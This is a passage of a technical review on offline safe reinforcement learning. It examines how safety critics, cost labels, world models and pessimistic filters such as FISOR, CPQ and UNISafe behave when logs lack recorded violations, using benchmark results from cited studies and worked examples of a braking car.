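The evidence also comes from inputs with many dimensions, whereas the car's state is just two numbers. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports a different result for simple feedforward networks with the common ReLU activation. When such a network is very wide and trained with gradient descent, its predictions become linear along any direction from the origin. If that line slopes, the predictions don't settle at an average and may eventually cross zero. But constant labels provide no slope to extend, so a critic trained on them would probably stay near −1 for a long way in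 every direction.

### World models that skip the crash

A critic can train on recorded steps and also on futures generated by a world model, which predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. These futures could include violations that never occur in the log. However, the world model learns from the same log, so its predictions are least reliable where the log has no data.

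*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the images used to train the world model never showed it entering the rectangle. When the model predicted a course that led into the rectangle, the next image it generated showed the car in a safe position elsewhere. Seo and colleagues explain that generative world models often produce familiar outputs even from unfamiliar inputs.

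One such jump can make the critic classify a dangerous state as safe. If the model replaces a crash with a familiar safe state, the target for the preceding step becomes negative, and the Bellman operator propagates this error to earlier states. As with OOD actions, the minimum over actions makes the problem worse because it may select the action whose prediction contains the jump.

The error can also affect failures that appear in the log. In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The data contained 1,000 expert runs that never entered the infeasible region and 50 random runs that could hit the obstacle. The true region is easy to compute for such a simple car, so Seo and colleagues could check the learned region against it. A safety filter trained on the world model's predictions with Nakamura and colleagues' earlier method classed infeasible states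 as safe. The experts had turned away near the boundary, so the world model had little data there.

Making the critic generally pessimistic about unfamiliar actions may not solve this. Seo and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The arm's controller failed in 41 percent of trials without a filter and in 30 percent with the plain world-model filter. They also adapted CQL and COMBO, two standard offline methods that penalise unfamiliar actions during training, and the failure rates were 33 percent with CQL and 41 percent with COMBO. COMBO intervened about 55 percent of the time and still failed as often as the unfiltered controller, so its interventions evidently had little to do with where the danger was.

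A wrong model can also appear reliable. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The model underestimated how far the car moved per step, and the existing filters built on it failed to prevent the car from hitting an obstacle. One filter measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several separately trained predictors. This disagreement stayed low until the collision because all the predictors made similar errors.

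Another filter based its warning score on the difference between the critic's value and the critic's own training target. The score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the slippery zone. The value and target came from the same wrong model, so their agreement showed only that the critic was consistent with itself. For the same reason, the zero training loss in the collapse doesn't show that the critic was right. The training data in the slippery-zone test included collisions, so the critic failed because the dynamics changed, not because the data lacked failures.

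### How reward leads to the errors

A critic's mistake does harm only if the controller acts on it, and a controller that maximises reward tends to find the mistakes. Suppose it can choose among 100 routes. Ten are shortcuts that end in a crash, and each shortcut has a higher reward than any safe route. A critic that accepts all 90 safe routes and rejects nine of the shortcuts classifies 99 of the 100 routes correctly. The controller will still take the tenth shortcut every time, because it has the highest reward of the routes the critic accepts.

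This selection effect is strong wherever danger and reward go together. In Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, simulated robots get more reward the faster they run, but they must stay under a speed limit. If the critic classes speeds above the limit as safe, the policy has no incentive to slow down. In the navigation tasks, the quickest route to a goal can pass through a hazard.

FISOR's restriction to logged actions gives some protection, but only if the policy copies the log perfectly. A learned policy makes small errors at each step, and these can add up until the robot reaches a state where the log has no actions to imitate. Reward weighting can make this happen sooner by concentrating the policy on a small part of the recorded behaviour.

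### What happened when the violations were removed

Xue and colleagues ran their safe-only experiment on 12 navigation tasks and 5 velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The logs still contained both feasible states and safe-but-infeasible ones. Each result averages 20 test runs for each of three random seeds. They divided costs by 10 and counted a task as safe if the average was at most 1, so a "safe" controller could still incur an average of 10 units of cost per run.

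Behavior cloning, the simplest method tested, imitates all logged actions equally. CDT is a sequence model that imitates actions suited to a requested reward and cost. CAPS and LSPC, like FISOR, combine learned safety critics with a form of weighted imitation. CCAC overestimates some costs by design.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost (limit 1) | Safe tasks out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
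| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| CCAC | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 |

Behavior cloning exceeded the limit on every task even though it learned only from safe states. Xue and colleagues say this happened because it cannot tell feasible states from infeasible ones. If the log contains actions that lead toward a violation but not the violation, cloning copies those actions.

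FISOR had a higher cost than cloning on 14 of the 17 tasks. The collapse accounts for most of the difference. Cloning has no safety critic to fail, and it doesn't favor high-reward actions, so it reproduces the log's mixture of bold and cautious actions. FISOR does favor high-reward actions, so when its critic fails, it selects the bold ones. It earned more reward than cloning on all 12 navigation tasks and had a higher cost on 11 of them. The largest cost increase was on CarButton1, where a car-like robot has to press the correct buttons. FISOR's reward there was 0.47 and its cost was 28.01, compared with −0.09 and 3.32 for cloning.

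The pursuit of reward doesn't explain every result. On the velocity tasks for two walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, FISOR earned less reward than behavior cloning and still had a higher cost. The policy may have failed once it left the logged states, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

Xue and colleagues examined the critic on a separate task, Ant Circle, in which a four-legged robot earns reward for staying close to a circle and breaks the rule if it crosses a line on the left or right. When trained without unsafe data, FISOR's critic, V_h, could not separate the feasible states in the log from the infeasible ones. The policy followed the reward, drifted from the logged states and often crossed the lines.

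For comparison, they trained FISOR on the same task with many additional unsafe samples. It then performed about as well as their own method, PROCO, which had no real violations to learn from here and generated artificial ones from a written rule and a world model. Since both FISOR runs used the same task and algorithm, the missing violations are the most likely cause of the failure. This is only one task, but it shows the critic's failure directly, whereas the 17-task averages show only the consequences.

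### Why conservative cost estimates did not help

*Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces CCAC, which should in principle resist false safety because it raises the estimated cost of actions it classes as OOD. But Guo and colleagues use "OOD" unusually, to mean any state-action pair that would take the run over its cost budget, whether or not the log contains similar pairs.

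A classifier learns to recognise these pairs from the costs in the log. Each run starts with a budget equal to its total cost, and the budget falls as the run incurs costs. During training, the method draws a comparison budget at random from the log and labels a pair OOD if the pair's own budget is larger. If the log contains no costs, every budget is zero, so the method labels every pair "within budget". The classifier should then collapse like the feasibility classifier, leaving the cost critic with nothing to penalise. Xue and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it follows from how CCAC assigns its labels.

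Guo and colleagues add no penalty to CCAC's reward estimates because they rely on the raised costs to keep the policy close to the data. Once the cost penalty disappears, no other penalty keeps the policy from favoring an action whose reward is overestimated by accident.

CCAC's results are consistent with this. On a reward scale where the worst logged run scores 0 and the best scores 1, it scored 1.51 on the HalfCheetah velocity task, at a cost of 97.03. Without that task, its average cost would be 7.27, which is below FISOR's. CCAC also did poorly on the three tasks where it was safe, with rewards of 0.00, −1.01 and −1.51.

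### How much worse is FISOR without violations?

Zheng and colleagues used nine of these tasks in the original FISOR experiments, where they trained on the full data, including violations. On these nine tasks, which both studies score on the same cost scale, FISOR's average cost was 0.35 with the full data and 12.63 with only safe data.

The two studies differ in more than the missing violations. Xue and colleagues also used a modified version of the dataset and, for the velocity tasks, raised τ from 0.9 to 0.95, which makes the policy less cautious. The change in τ can't be the main reason for the higher cost, because the average cost also rose from 0.53 to 13.76 on the six navigation tasks, where both studies set τ to 0.9.

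Behavior cloning's average cost on the nine tasks fell from 6.05 to 4.42 in Xue and colleagues' set-up, probably because it had fewer bad actions to copy. If the remaining differences simply made the set-up harder, cloning should have done worse too.

Xue and colleagues also restored a random 10 percent of the unsafe data, in three different selections. FISOR's average cost over all 17 tasks fell from 10.70 to between 6.75 and 7.05, still about seven times the limit. The benefit varied widely by task, with the cost falling from 16.13 to at most 0.02 on HalfCheetah but only from 25.96 to between 16 and 20 on CarButton2.

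## What do sparse or yes-or-no cost labels do to the boundary?

A safety critic can learn from a violation only if the log labels it, and the type of label affects where the learned boundary falls. A graded label gives the size of h, such as the distance to an obstacle, at every step. A yes-or-no label records only whether the step broke the rule. Many logs contain even less detail, such as one label for a whole run.

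### What a graded label adds to safe data

The cautious driver approaches the wall at 20 m/s and never brakes harder than 2 m/s². With h = −d, a car that starts braking at that rate 120 m from the wall stops 20 m short, so its feasibility value under the logged actions is −20, ignoring discounting. At 110 m the value is −10. A straight line through these values crosses zero at 100 m, which gives an estimate of the boundary even though every logged trajectory is safe. The estimate is over-conservative because it reflects how hard the driver braked rather than how hard the car can brake. With yes-or-no labels, both states have a value of −1, so the line through them is flat and never reaches zero.

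Whoever defined the label supplied the extra information, because computing h = −d requires knowing where the wall is. That information helps outside the logged data only if the critic extrapolates the trend, and Kang and colleagues found that network predictions often drift toward a constant instead.

FISOR's learned region matched the true one well in a toy navigation task, but Zheng and colleagues used a graded label there. The label, h, was the radius of a hazard minus the distance to the nearest hazard, and half of the 100,000 logged steps came from a randomly initialised policy. On the DSRL tasks, FISOR has only yes-or-no labels, so the toy result is little evidence of how accurate its regions are on those tasks.

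Where a simulator reports only collisions, engineers can first learn a graded h from the yes-or-no labels. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* for a simulated humanoid robot that must place an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. They trained a classifier to put failures on one side of zero and safe images on the other, each at least a fixed margin away. They also added a penalty to keep the output's slope between the two groups near a chosen value, then used the output as h. But the labels don't determine where zero should fall between the nearest safe image and the nearest failure, and the method needs failures to train on.

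A classifier that matches the labels well can still produce a poor safety filter. With an image encoder called DINO, the classifier's output had a correlation of 0.62 with the failure labels, but the resulting filter allowed an average of 4.62 violating states per episode, compared with 4.98 without a filter. With a more compact version of the encoder, the correlation was only 0.45, but the filter reduced the average to 0.42 violating states per episode.

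### How an arbitrary number moves the boundary

To use yes-or-no labels in the feasible Bellman operator, someone has to turn them into numbers. The common encoding sets h = −1 for safe states and h = M for violations, with M = 25 in FISOR. Suppose a violation is unavoidable, and let V_k be the value k steps before it. At the violation itself, V_0 = M. Every earlier state has h = −1, so

V_k = (1−γ)·(−1) + γ·V_{k−1}.

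Adding 1 to both sides gives V_k + 1 = γ·(V_{k−1} + 1). Each step back therefore multiplies V + 1 by γ, and

V_k = γ^k·(M + 1) − 1.

The critic classes the state as infeasible while V_k is above zero, which requires k < ln(M + 1) / (−ln γ). With γ = 0.99, it classes states as infeasible up to 324 steps before the violation if M = 25, but only up to 68 steps before if M = 1. The log and the car are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the arbitrary choice of M.

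Zheng and colleagues chose M = 25 because FISOR worked best when the average predicted V_h was around zero, which they could check without running the controller. But that average depends on how many violations the log contains, and that number need not be related to how far ahead a violation becomes unavoidable. In separate imitation experiments, they used M = 1.

FISOR uses γ = 0.99 in practice, and Keswani and colleagues (2026) kept that value, along with M = 25 and τ = 0.9. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a much shorter warning. It labels a logged step unsafe if the largest discounted cost that follows within a fixed horizon is above 0.5. The discount factor is 0.95, so a violation with a cost of 1 extends the unsafe label back only 13 steps.

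Whether a warning is long enough also depends on how often the log records a step. Suppose a log records the crash from 24 m under full braking at 100 steps a second. The car reaches the wall 2 seconds, or 200 steps, later. With M = 25, the value at 24 m is about 2.5, which correctly marks the state as infeasible. With M = 1, the value is about −0.7, which wrongly marks it as feasible. Under Tao and colleagues' settings, the unsafe label would start about 0.6 m from the wall.

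On some benchmark tasks, the warning period is longer than the run. Judging from Keswani and colleagues' step counts, test runs last about 200 steps on DroneRun and 300 on CarCircle, so with M = 25 a violation that was unavoidable from the start would give a positive value at every step. Runs on Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks last 1,000 steps. Covering a run of that length would take an M of about 23,000 with γ = 0.99, but M = 25 would be enough if γ were raised to 0.997.

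Graded labels don't solve the discounting problem and can make it worse. In the same 100-steps-per-second log, a critic with h = −d and γ = 0.99 would give the car at 24 m a value of about −11, because each early step pulls the value toward that step's large negative label. Even γ = 0.999 would leave the value slightly below zero. For this crash, the yes-or-no label with M = 25 produces the correct result and the graded label doesn't, although the graded label is more informative when the log contains no crashes.

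### When dangerous actions hide a safe one

A larger M lengthens the warning but also makes the critic more likely to reject feasible states. Suppose that 60 percent of the logged actions in some state lead to a value of −1 and 40 percent lead to 25. The state is feasible because a safe action exists, so V_h should be −1. FISOR's reversed expectile with τ = 0.9 instead gives

V_h = (0.9·0.6·(−1) + 0.1·0.4·25) / (0.9·0.6 + 0.1·0.4) = 0.46 / 0.58 ≈ 0.79.

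The critic therefore classifies the state as infeasible even though most of the logged actions were safe. With τ = 0.9, it classifies a state as infeasible when the share of dangerous actions exceeds 9/(M + 9). The table shows the trade-off for several values of M.

| M | Steps of warning (γ = 0.99) | Share of dangerous actions above which a state is classed as infeasible (τ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
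| 1 | 68 | 90% |
| 5 | 178 | 64% |
| 25 | 324 | 26% |
| 100 | 459 | 8% |

Raising τ reduces this error. At τ = 0.95, the value in the example falls to −0.12, which is on the correct side of zero. But a higher τ also makes V_h follow the lowest Q_h estimates more closely, including any that are too low by chance.

The false alarm can spread to earlier states. If the log contains only one action at each step leading up to the state, a value of 0.79 also keeps the values at the previous 58 steps above zero. The problem is milder when the violation is further away. If the dangerous actions lead to a violation 100 steps later, their value is 8.5 instead of 25, and the critic rejects the state only if they make up more than 51 percent of the logged actions there.

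In this example, the error reduces reward rather than safety. FISOR weights actions in states it classifies as infeasible by exp(−5·A_h). The safe actions have A_h = −1.79 and the dangerous ones have A_h = 24.21, so the dangerous actions get almost no weight. The controller still selects a safe action, but it no longer uses reward to select among the safe ones.

Keswani and colleagues measured how often their critic, which uses this encoding, made each kind of error. At each step of their test runs, they compared the sign of Q_h for the chosen action with whether a violation followed later in the run. On the three tasks with violations, the critic classed the action as feasible at 12.5 to 25.7 percent of the steps before or during a violation. On all five tasks, it classed the action as infeasible at 9 to 32 percent of the steps with no later violation. These rates partly reflect the controller,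 because some of the violations may have been avoidable. Still, the critic made both errors even though it had trained on the full DSRL data, which includes plenty of violations.

### Why cumulative cost is sensitive to small errors

A critic that predicts total future cost needs no M, because it can use the recorded costs directly. But the correct prediction for a perfectly safe state is then exactly zero, which leaves almost no room for error. Zheng and colleagues counted a state in their toy task as feasible if its predicted cost was at most 0.001, so an overestimate of 0.01 would put a perfectly safe state outside the region. With the −1 and 25 encoding, the overestimate would have to exceed 1.

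On the eight tasks used to test FISOR with such a critic, its average reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03 and its average cost rose from 0.10 to 1.12, just over the limit. The cost reached 5.12 on DroneRun and 2.16 on CarCircle.

An infeasible region that is too large leads to more violations rather than fewer, possibly because the controller picks actions by their predicted safety in states it classifies as infeasible. If the predicted costs of all the actions are close to zero, the differences between them may be mostly error, so the controller could easily pick a worse action. Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation. A budget well above zero would make small errors matter less, but it would also permit violations.

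### Missing, false and late marks

The calculations so far assume that the log marks every violation at the right step. Suppose a one-step violation happens many times in similar states, but the log marks only a share q of the cases. With M = 25, a critic that averages over these cases still gives a positive value if q is above about 4 percent, where an average of −1 and 25 crosses zero. If the network fits each case separately, the unmarked violations look like safe outcomes, and q must exceed roughly the 26 percent in the table.

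A large M therefore helps when marks are missing but makes false marks more harmful. If a faulty sensor reports a violation on one in 20 visits to a safe state, the average value is 0.3, and the critic classifies the state as infeasible.

Marking a violation late usually does less damage than marking it early. If a car enters the failure set at step 500 and the log marks it at step 510, the operator propagates the violation back to the steps in between. The sign of the learned value is wrong there only if the data also shows a way out of the failure set before the marked step. An early mark is harder to correct because it assigns a violation to a state that broke no rule, and the maximum in the operator keeps that violation in the state's value.

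A single label for a whole run is harder to use, because copying it onto every step would mark even the start of an unsafe run as a violation. If safe and unsafe runs begin in similar states, a critic that averages over both kinds of run would classify those states as infeasible once more than 4 percent of runs were unsafe.

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, instead estimate how much each step contributed to the run's label, using varied runs that someone has marked safe or unsafe. Their method requests more labels during training, which is impossible with a fixed log. Other methods avoid the difficulty by assuming more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) points out that earlier work often requires feedback on every state or limits the constraint to simple forms, such as linear functions.

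### What a supervisor's stop reveals

A supervisor who halts a run provides both a label and a time. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023) proposes a way to learn constraints from these stops and reports a user study of how people give them. If the log records each stop, engineers can set h = 25 at that step, which gives the critic a value to propagate backward even though no crash occurred.

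The critic then learns which states lead to a supervisor stop, so the boundary reflects the supervisor's judgement. A nervous supervisor who halts the car whenever it comes within 60 m of the wall at 20 m/s would exclude 35 m of usable road. A supervisor who waits until the car is 15 m away distorts the boundary less, provided the log also contains hard braking from various distances. Runs that begin braking too late still end in a supervisor stop, and the operator propagates that label back past the point where braking should have begun.

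A stop marks one step, although the mistake that led to it may have happened much earlier. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, spread the cost of a stop over the steps before it. Each run has a total cost C of 1 if a supervisor stopped it and 0 otherwise. A recurrent neural network, which reads the run one step at a time, learns to predict C. The inferred cost of step t is the change in its prediction,

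c̃_t = Ĉ_t − Ĉ_{t−1},

where Ĉ_t is the prediction after step t and the prediction before the first step is zero. The last step also receives the correction C − Ĉ_T, so the costs always add up to C.

Suppose the predictions during a stopped run are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The inferred costs are 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.4, the last of which includes a correction of 0.1. The third step has the largest cost because the prediction rose most there. A standard offline method then learns a policy from these costs under a budget.

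Gelo and colleagues prove that this redistribution leaves every policy's expected total cost unchanged, so the same policies meet the budget and the same one is best. The proof covers undiscounted totals and holds no matter how poor the predictions are. For example, a network that always predicted zero would leave the original mark at the last step. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the cost falls on the step that caused the stop.

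The theorem also doesn't carry over to V_h, which depends on the worst step rather than the total. For example, a run that nobody stopped, with predictions of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, has inferred costs of 0.1, 0.5 and −0.6. The last cost cancels the first two, so the total is zero, but the maximum is still 0.5. A feasibility critic that used these costs as h could therefore class a safe run as a violation.

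### How well does cost redistribution work?

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that must reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. For each task, they generated 5,000 episodes with policies that pursued reward and ignored safety. An automatic evaluator ended each episode at its first unsafe step, which on the highway meant coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle.

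They compared four versions of the same offline learner. One ignored cost, and another used only the original cost label at the step where the run ended. The third used a classifier that predicted whether each step belonged to an unsafe run and whether the run ended there, then added the two predictions. The fourth used the redistributed costs. For each version, they tried five budgets, trained three policies per budget, and tested the policy with the fewest violations on 1,000 new episodes.

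Redistribution reduced violation rates roughly fivefold across the two tasks. On the highway, where half the data in the main test came from random driving, the reward did not differ significantly from that of the version that ignored cost (p = 0.35), but with so few training runs the test could have missed a moderate drop in reward. The reported violation rates may be optimistic for a strictly offline setting if choosing the safest policy required trial runs, which someone with only a log could not do.

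Maps of the learned costs suggest why the method helped. With only the original marks, the critic predicted almost no cost outside the unsafe configuration, even when the car was dangerously close to another vehicle. The classifier's warning covered a slightly larger area. With redistributed costs, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic. The method thus learned a graded signal from yes-or-no labels, but this signal measures how closely a situation resembles the lead-up to a stop, while h = −d measures a physical distance.

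Labelling errors also raised violation rates less with redistribution than with the original marks or the classifier. Gelo and colleagues tested this by moving the stops by up to 15 steps in either direction and, separately, by reversing the labels of 20 percent of the runs and placing the false stops at random times. The improvement also held when the data came only from the reward-seeking policies or only from random actions.

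Gelo and colleagues conclude that stop-feedback is enough for learning safe policies offline. Their experiments support this when the logs contain many stops and the evaluator recognises every violation as it happens. Human supervisors often step in before a violation. A log like the cautious driver's might contain no stops, leaving no cost to redistribute.

Gelo and colleagues warn that the opposite imbalance, data dominated by unsafe runs, can make the policy over-conservative. A strict budget had a similar effect in their tests, where the car left the highway entirely to avoid traffic. They also caution that the network learns which situations tend to precede a stop, not which actions cause it. For example, if most stopped runs happened to pass through one lane, the network could assign a cost to driving in that lane even if the lane was safe.

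## What is lost by treating everything unseen as unsafe?

A critic trained without violations tends to class unfamiliar states as feasible. Classing them as infeasible instead prevents many crashes, but it also rules out states that are safe. With the cautious driver's log, this pessimism excludes every distance from 25 to 100 m at 20 m/s, although the car could stop from any of them.

### The case for pessimism

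Mistaking an unsafe state for a safe one usually does far more harm than the reverse. Suppose that entering an unfamiliar state gains g if the state is feasible and loses L if it isn't, and let p be the probability that it isn't. Entering is worthwhile only if (1−p)·g is greater than p·L, so p must be below g/(g+L). If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as losing the 3.75 seconds that late braking saves, p must be below about 0.1 percent. We can't conclude from the driver's log that p is that low, because a car that can't brake harder than 2 m/s² would have produced the same log and couldn't stop within 99 m.

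Pessimism also keeps a learned critic close to its data. A safety filter overrides a controller's action when the critic predicts a violation, and each override changes where the system goes next. Tabbara and Sibai (2025) point out in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* that the system therefore reaches different states with the filter in use than those in the filter's training data. Engineers often correct for this by collecting new runs with the filter on and retraining, which isn't possible with a fixed log.

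### Half the speed, and sometimes a crash

At a distance of d metres from the wall, the driver's log supports speeds up to 2√d m/s, while the brakes allow up to 4√d m/s. Treating everything unseen as unsafe therefore halves the car's top speed at every distance.

Pessimism about unfamiliar actions can make a controller unsafe as well as slow. Suppose the car rounds a bend at 20 m/s and the wall is 60 m ahead. Full braking would stop it with 35 m to spare. But no driver in the log braked harder than 2 m/s², so a controller that avoids unfamiliar actions brakes at only 2 m/s² and hits the wall at 12.6 m/s.

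Treating only unfamiliar states as unsafe needn't have this effect. After one second of full braking, the car is 44 m from the wall and travelling at 12 m/s, which is back inside the region the driver covered, so the controller could choose full braking. But it would have to predict what full braking does, and the log contains no examples of it.

### CPQ: a high cost for unfamiliar actions

In 2022, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) applied pessimism to actions. According to the survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), CPQ first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs it, to learn which actions are usual in each logged state. It then generates other actions and keeps those whose codes are far from those typical for that state, counting them as out-of-distribution (OOD).

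A safety critic Q_c predicts total future cost. For a logged state-action pair, training moves Q_c toward the usual target, the recorded cost plus the discounted prediction for the next step. For an out-of-distribution (OOD) action, the loss includes the term −λ·Q_c, so minimizing the loss raises the predicted cost. The policy then looks for reward among actions with low predicted cost, which should exclude the OOD ones.

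The penalty does not depend on what an action does, so it raises the predicted cost of full braking just as it does for accelerating into the wall. It can also distort the values of logged actions. If the autoencoder wrongly flags an action whose proper target is y, and the two parts of the loss have equal weight, the loss becomes (Q_c − y)² − λ·Q_c. This is smallest at Q_c = y + λ/2, so a safe action, with y = 0, gets a predicted cost of λ/2. The targets for earlier steps include this prediction, so the error spreads back along the run.

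*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares seven methods on 17 tasks from the DSRL benchmark. CPQ met the cost limit on all nine driving tasks but earned a negative reward on every one, while the other six methods each averaged a reward of at least 0.40 on these tasks. On the eight tasks with simulated robots, CPQ exceeded the limit four times, and its cost on BallRun was 13.67 times the limit. Its pessimism therefore gave up nearly all the reward on the driving tasks without ensuring safety on the robot tasks.

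### Conservative barrier functions

Tabbara and Sibai apply pessimism to states instead. They train a barrier function B, here with B ≤ 0 for safe states, on runs whose states are labeled safe or unsafe. Their loss has six terms. Two push B below zero at safe states and above zero at unsafe ones. A third penalizes B for rising faster than −γB in steps that end in a safe state, and this limit shrinks to zero at the boundary. A fourth pushes B to exceed the limit in steps that end in an unsafe state. A fifth discourages large jumps in B between consecutive states.

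The sixth term makes the function conservative. At each safe logged state, the method samples random actions and uses a learned dynamics model to predict where they lead. It then raises B at the predicted states, mainly the ones that look safest. For example, if three predicted states have values of −4, −1 and 2, and the setting that controls this focus is 1, about 95 percent of the upward push falls on the state at −4. The other five terms hold B down only at familiar safe states.

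The idea comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which also pushes the logged examples in the opposite direction. Tabbara and Sibai leave out that second push so that the labels determine B at logged states. When the controller runs, the filter considers only actions that keep B within its rate limit and picks the one closest to the action the controller proposed.

The conservative term made no difference in a simple navigation task, where the plain barrier function already prevented every collision. It helped with camera images. Without a filter, a controller that imitated all the recorded runs collided in 36 percent of trials and reached its goal in 98 percent. With the plain barrier, it collided in 6 percent and reached its goal in 68 percent. With the conservative barrier, it never collided and reached its goal in 86 percent, so a more pessimistic filter doesn't always interfere more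 with the task. On a swimming robot with a speed limit, the conservative filter cut the average cost over five controllers from 1.49 to 0.59, while the plain barrier raised it to 2.34.

These tests used both safe and unsafe runs. The driver's log would leave two of the six terms without examples, and the conservative term would be the main one pushing any value above zero. The boundary's position would then depend on that term's weight and on how smoothly the network extrapolates, neither of which is related to the car's brakes. Tabbara and Sibai report that the conservative term needs tuning to classify out-of-distribution states as unsafe, and they offer no formal guarantee.

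### UNISafe: uncertainty as a violation

Seo and colleagues built UNISafe to avoid both known failures and unreliable predictions from their world model. Unreliable predictions matter because, as their steering example showed, a world model can predict a familiar safe scene when the real outcome would be an unfamiliar crash.

They first train several small networks to predict the world model's next state, ten for the simulated car and five for the robot arm. Each starts from different random weights and outputs a mean and a spread. The networks tend to agree where they have data and to disagree where they don't. The uncertainty score u is the entropy, or overall spread, of the combined predictions minus the average entropy of the separate ones. For two networks with equal spread σ whose means are Δ apart, in one dimension, the score is

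u = −ln[ (1 + e^(−Δ²/4σ²)) / 2 ].

Predictions 2 m apart give a score of 0.38 if each has a spread of 1 m, but only 0.005 if each has a spread of 10 m. In the second case the networks all predict a noisy outcome, which is different from a lack of knowledge about the outcome.

A prediction counts as OOD when its score exceeds a threshold ε. For the car, Seo and colleagues held back 500 runs. For each run, they found the score that 95 percent of the steps stayed below, and they set ε to the 476th smallest of these 500 scores. This calibration limits false alarms on familiar runs but doesn't control how many dangers the filter misses.

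Finally, they replace the violation function with

h̃ = max{ h, κ·(u − ε) }, where κ is a positive constant.

An uncertain prediction now counts as a violation, just as a crash does. The feasible Bellman operator carries both kinds of violation back through imagined futures, so the resulting region excludes states from which the system will reach one or the other whatever it does. The learned fallback policy steers toward familiar, safe states. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the filter stops the robot and requests human help. Stopping is reasonable for an arm on a table, but a car at 20 m/s can't stop immediately because it has to brake first.

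### When the edge of the data is the edge of safety

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated car that moved at 1 m/s and could only steer. The car had to stay within 0.6 m of a centre line, and the log held 1,000 runs, all within that limit. UNISafe correctly classified 93 percent of feasible states and 95 percent of infeasible ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 0.94.

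The result depended heavily on the threshold ε. Raising it by 0.3 cut correct detection of infeasible states from 95 to 43 percent. Lowering it by 0.3 barely changed detection, at 96 percent, but reduced the share of feasible states classified correctly to 85 percent. With ten networks, the score can range from 0 to about 2.3, so 0.3 is a fairly small change. The calibration found a good value here without any examples of failure, but it was designed to find the edge of the data, which in this test was close to the safety boundary.

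UNISafe had no other information about the 0.6 m limit, so it could recognise 93 percent of the feasible states only because the runs had covered nearly all of them. Suppose we give the driver's log to a perfect detector of unfamiliar states and test it at 20 m/s on distances spread evenly from 0 to 200 m. It would correctly classify all 25 m of the infeasible range, but only 100 m of the 175 m feasible range. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.79, and no threshold would provide evidence that the other 75 m were safe.

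The round-obstacle test shows how much the benefit depends on what the log lacks. Seo and colleagues kept the 1,000 expert runs and varied the number of random runs, which were the only ones that could hit the obstacle. The table gives the balanced accuracy of UNISafe and of the same filter without the uncertainty score.

| Random runs added | Without uncertainty | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
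| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A filter that classified every state as feasible would get a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Pessimism helped most when the log had no random runs, and it made no difference once there were 500. But this log also favoured the method, because the experts' runs covered the feasible region up to its edge. The experts steered at random except at the boundary, where they took a safe action.

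In the obstacle task, the car could also leave the square area that the data covered. Everything outside the square was safe, but UNISafe would have treated it as dangerous. Seo and colleagues therefore tracked the car's true position and switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the square. They relied on their own knowledge that this area was safe, which the filter could not have learned from the log.

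### Fewer failures, more unfinished tasks

The robot arm's block-plucking task is a harder test because nobody arranged the data around the boundary. Each row of the table covers 1,000 trials.

| Filter | Failed | Timed out | Succeeded | Time overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7.2% |
| Trained on successes only | 28% | 1% | 71% | 13.5% |
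| Known failures and uncertainty (UNISafe) | 20% | 8% | 72% | 37.7% |

Treating uncertain states as failures, in addition to the known ones, reduced the failure rate by 10 percentage points, but timeouts rose by 7 points and successes by only 4. The filter also took control about five times as often. This may still be a good trade, since a robot that times out hasn't dropped anything. The filter trained only on successes did slightly better than the one that used only recorded failures, despite training on 1,500 runs instead of 3,000, but it still failed more often than the filter that combined uncertainty with known failures. Seo and colleagues conclude that detecting OOD states from successes alone isn't enough in complex settings, although the smaller dataset may account for some of the gap.

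How often a robot completes its task under a safety filter depends on how the filter measures uncertainty and on the controller it is used with. When Seo and colleagues used a score that doesn't separate noise from lack of knowledge, the failure rate fell to 18 percent, but 28 percent of trials timed out and only 54 percent succeeded, fewer than with no filter. With a controller that imitated 200 safe runs, UNISafe cut failures from 44 to 15 percent but raised timeouts from 4 to 28 percent.

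Seo and colleagues trained a controller with a milder form of pessimism, which did worse. It reduced the reward in proportion to the uncertainty of each step but didn't forbid any step. The controller failed in 63 percent of trials. Adding UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 26 percent, and a third of the trials timed out.

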